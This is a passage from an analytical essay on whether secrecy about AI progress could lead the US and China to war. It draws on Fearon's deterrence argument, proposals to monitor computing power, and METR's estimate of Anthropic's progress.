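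Its critics would rather reduce the reasons to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes restraint, mutual assurance and resilience in place of threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute the danger to the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple, much as the superpowers protected their nuclear forces so that neither could gain by striking first. A country that could survive being second for a while would have less reason to panic if it learned it was behind.

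Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's public assessment of Anthropic has already led many people to expect faster progress. He takes the assessment to mean that AI able to improve itself without human help (recursive self-improvement, or RSI) could be less than a year away. A foreign intelligence service could draw the same inference from this public assessment of an American company.

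### How much a war would cost

Fearon considers most of this alarm excessive. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and he argues in his chapter of the 2025 collection that AI is very unlikely to free either from the danger of losing its cities. He points to North Korea, whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion even though its population is 7 per cent of the American one and its economy is minuscule.

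To overcome nuclear deterrence, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores at almost the same moment, with thousands of steps that no one could rehearse under real conditions. The rival could add decoys cheaply. It could get around even a perfect missile shield by sending weapons by sea or smuggling them in beforehand. Governments could also take their nuclear command systems off any network that an AI might penetrate.

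If Fearon is right, mutual optimism cannot rule out a peaceful settlement between nuclear powers considering all-out war. When each side expects the war to cost it more than half the value of what is in dispute, both would prefer some peaceful division to fighting, even if both were certain of victory.

In a smaller war, Fearon expects the first country to exploit AI on the battlefield to have a better chance of seizing or holding territory that neither side regards as vital. He mentions that better targeting could help in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. If two governments expected such a war to stay limited, they might expect to lose little, and a modest disagreement about their AI would then be enough to lead them to fight. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which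 side cares more, and a government could learn little about that from AI.

Fearon also thinks AI could make governments more cautious. If each suspects that its rival's AI has penetrated its military networks, neither can be confident that a complicated operation will work, which could make war slightly less likely. This effect would disappear if one side could find every intrusion into its own systems and also disable its rival's systems, but he does not know whether that is realistic.

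Fearon's argument allows that a leader could misjudge the losses from a war. A government convinced, rightly or wrongly, that AI had neutralised its rival's weapons would expect to lose little. Fearon thinks a deliberate first strike for this reason is unlikely, because nobody could test the plan and few leaders would see enough to gain. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Either way, for AI secrecy to cause war between nuclear powers, a government would have to misjudge its likely losses as well as relative strength, which is a stronger assumption than ordinary private information.

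### What a rival could check

Some of what matters in AI is visible, because training a leading model takes many advanced chips and a lot of electricity. Kreps suggests that tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use could let governments signal their progress without intrusive inspections. She wants only enough openness for rivals to follow benchmark results and the scale of training. Brundage proposes that countries account for their computing power until the unexplained part is small enough to tolerate.

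These methods measure effort better than results. Stanford's institute for AI, Stanford HAI (2026), counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China, but this count does not show what either country has not released. If better methods contributed to the jump in Mythos Preview's scores, a count of chips would not have revealed it either. Brundage doubts that signals visible from outside could show whether a country was using its computers for civilian or military purposes.

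Closer inspection of AI has the same problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, where monitoring exposes secrets worth protecting. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the same collection that AI is an especially hard case because its civilian and military versions are often the same software, so inspectors would have to see a country's commercial secrets as well as its military ones. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel with common standards that make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones. Companies might join to keep government contracts and access to markets.

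Each government also has a reason to wait for the other to open its AI programme first, because, as Kreps concedes, a state that opens its programme when its rival does not may be worse off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argues that racing makes rivals more likely to race. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* models a trade that could give both sides a reason to stop, in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares others in return. In their model, when the rewards of being first are high, the trade works only if the gap between the two states is neither too wide nor too narrow, so they would need a fair idea of its size before they could agree.

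METR's work at Anthropic suggests how hard it would be to estimate a rival's AI progress. Anthropic gave the evaluators internal data on computing power and staff and let them conduct about fifteen interviews. After eleven weeks, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A rival government would have to make its estimate without this access.
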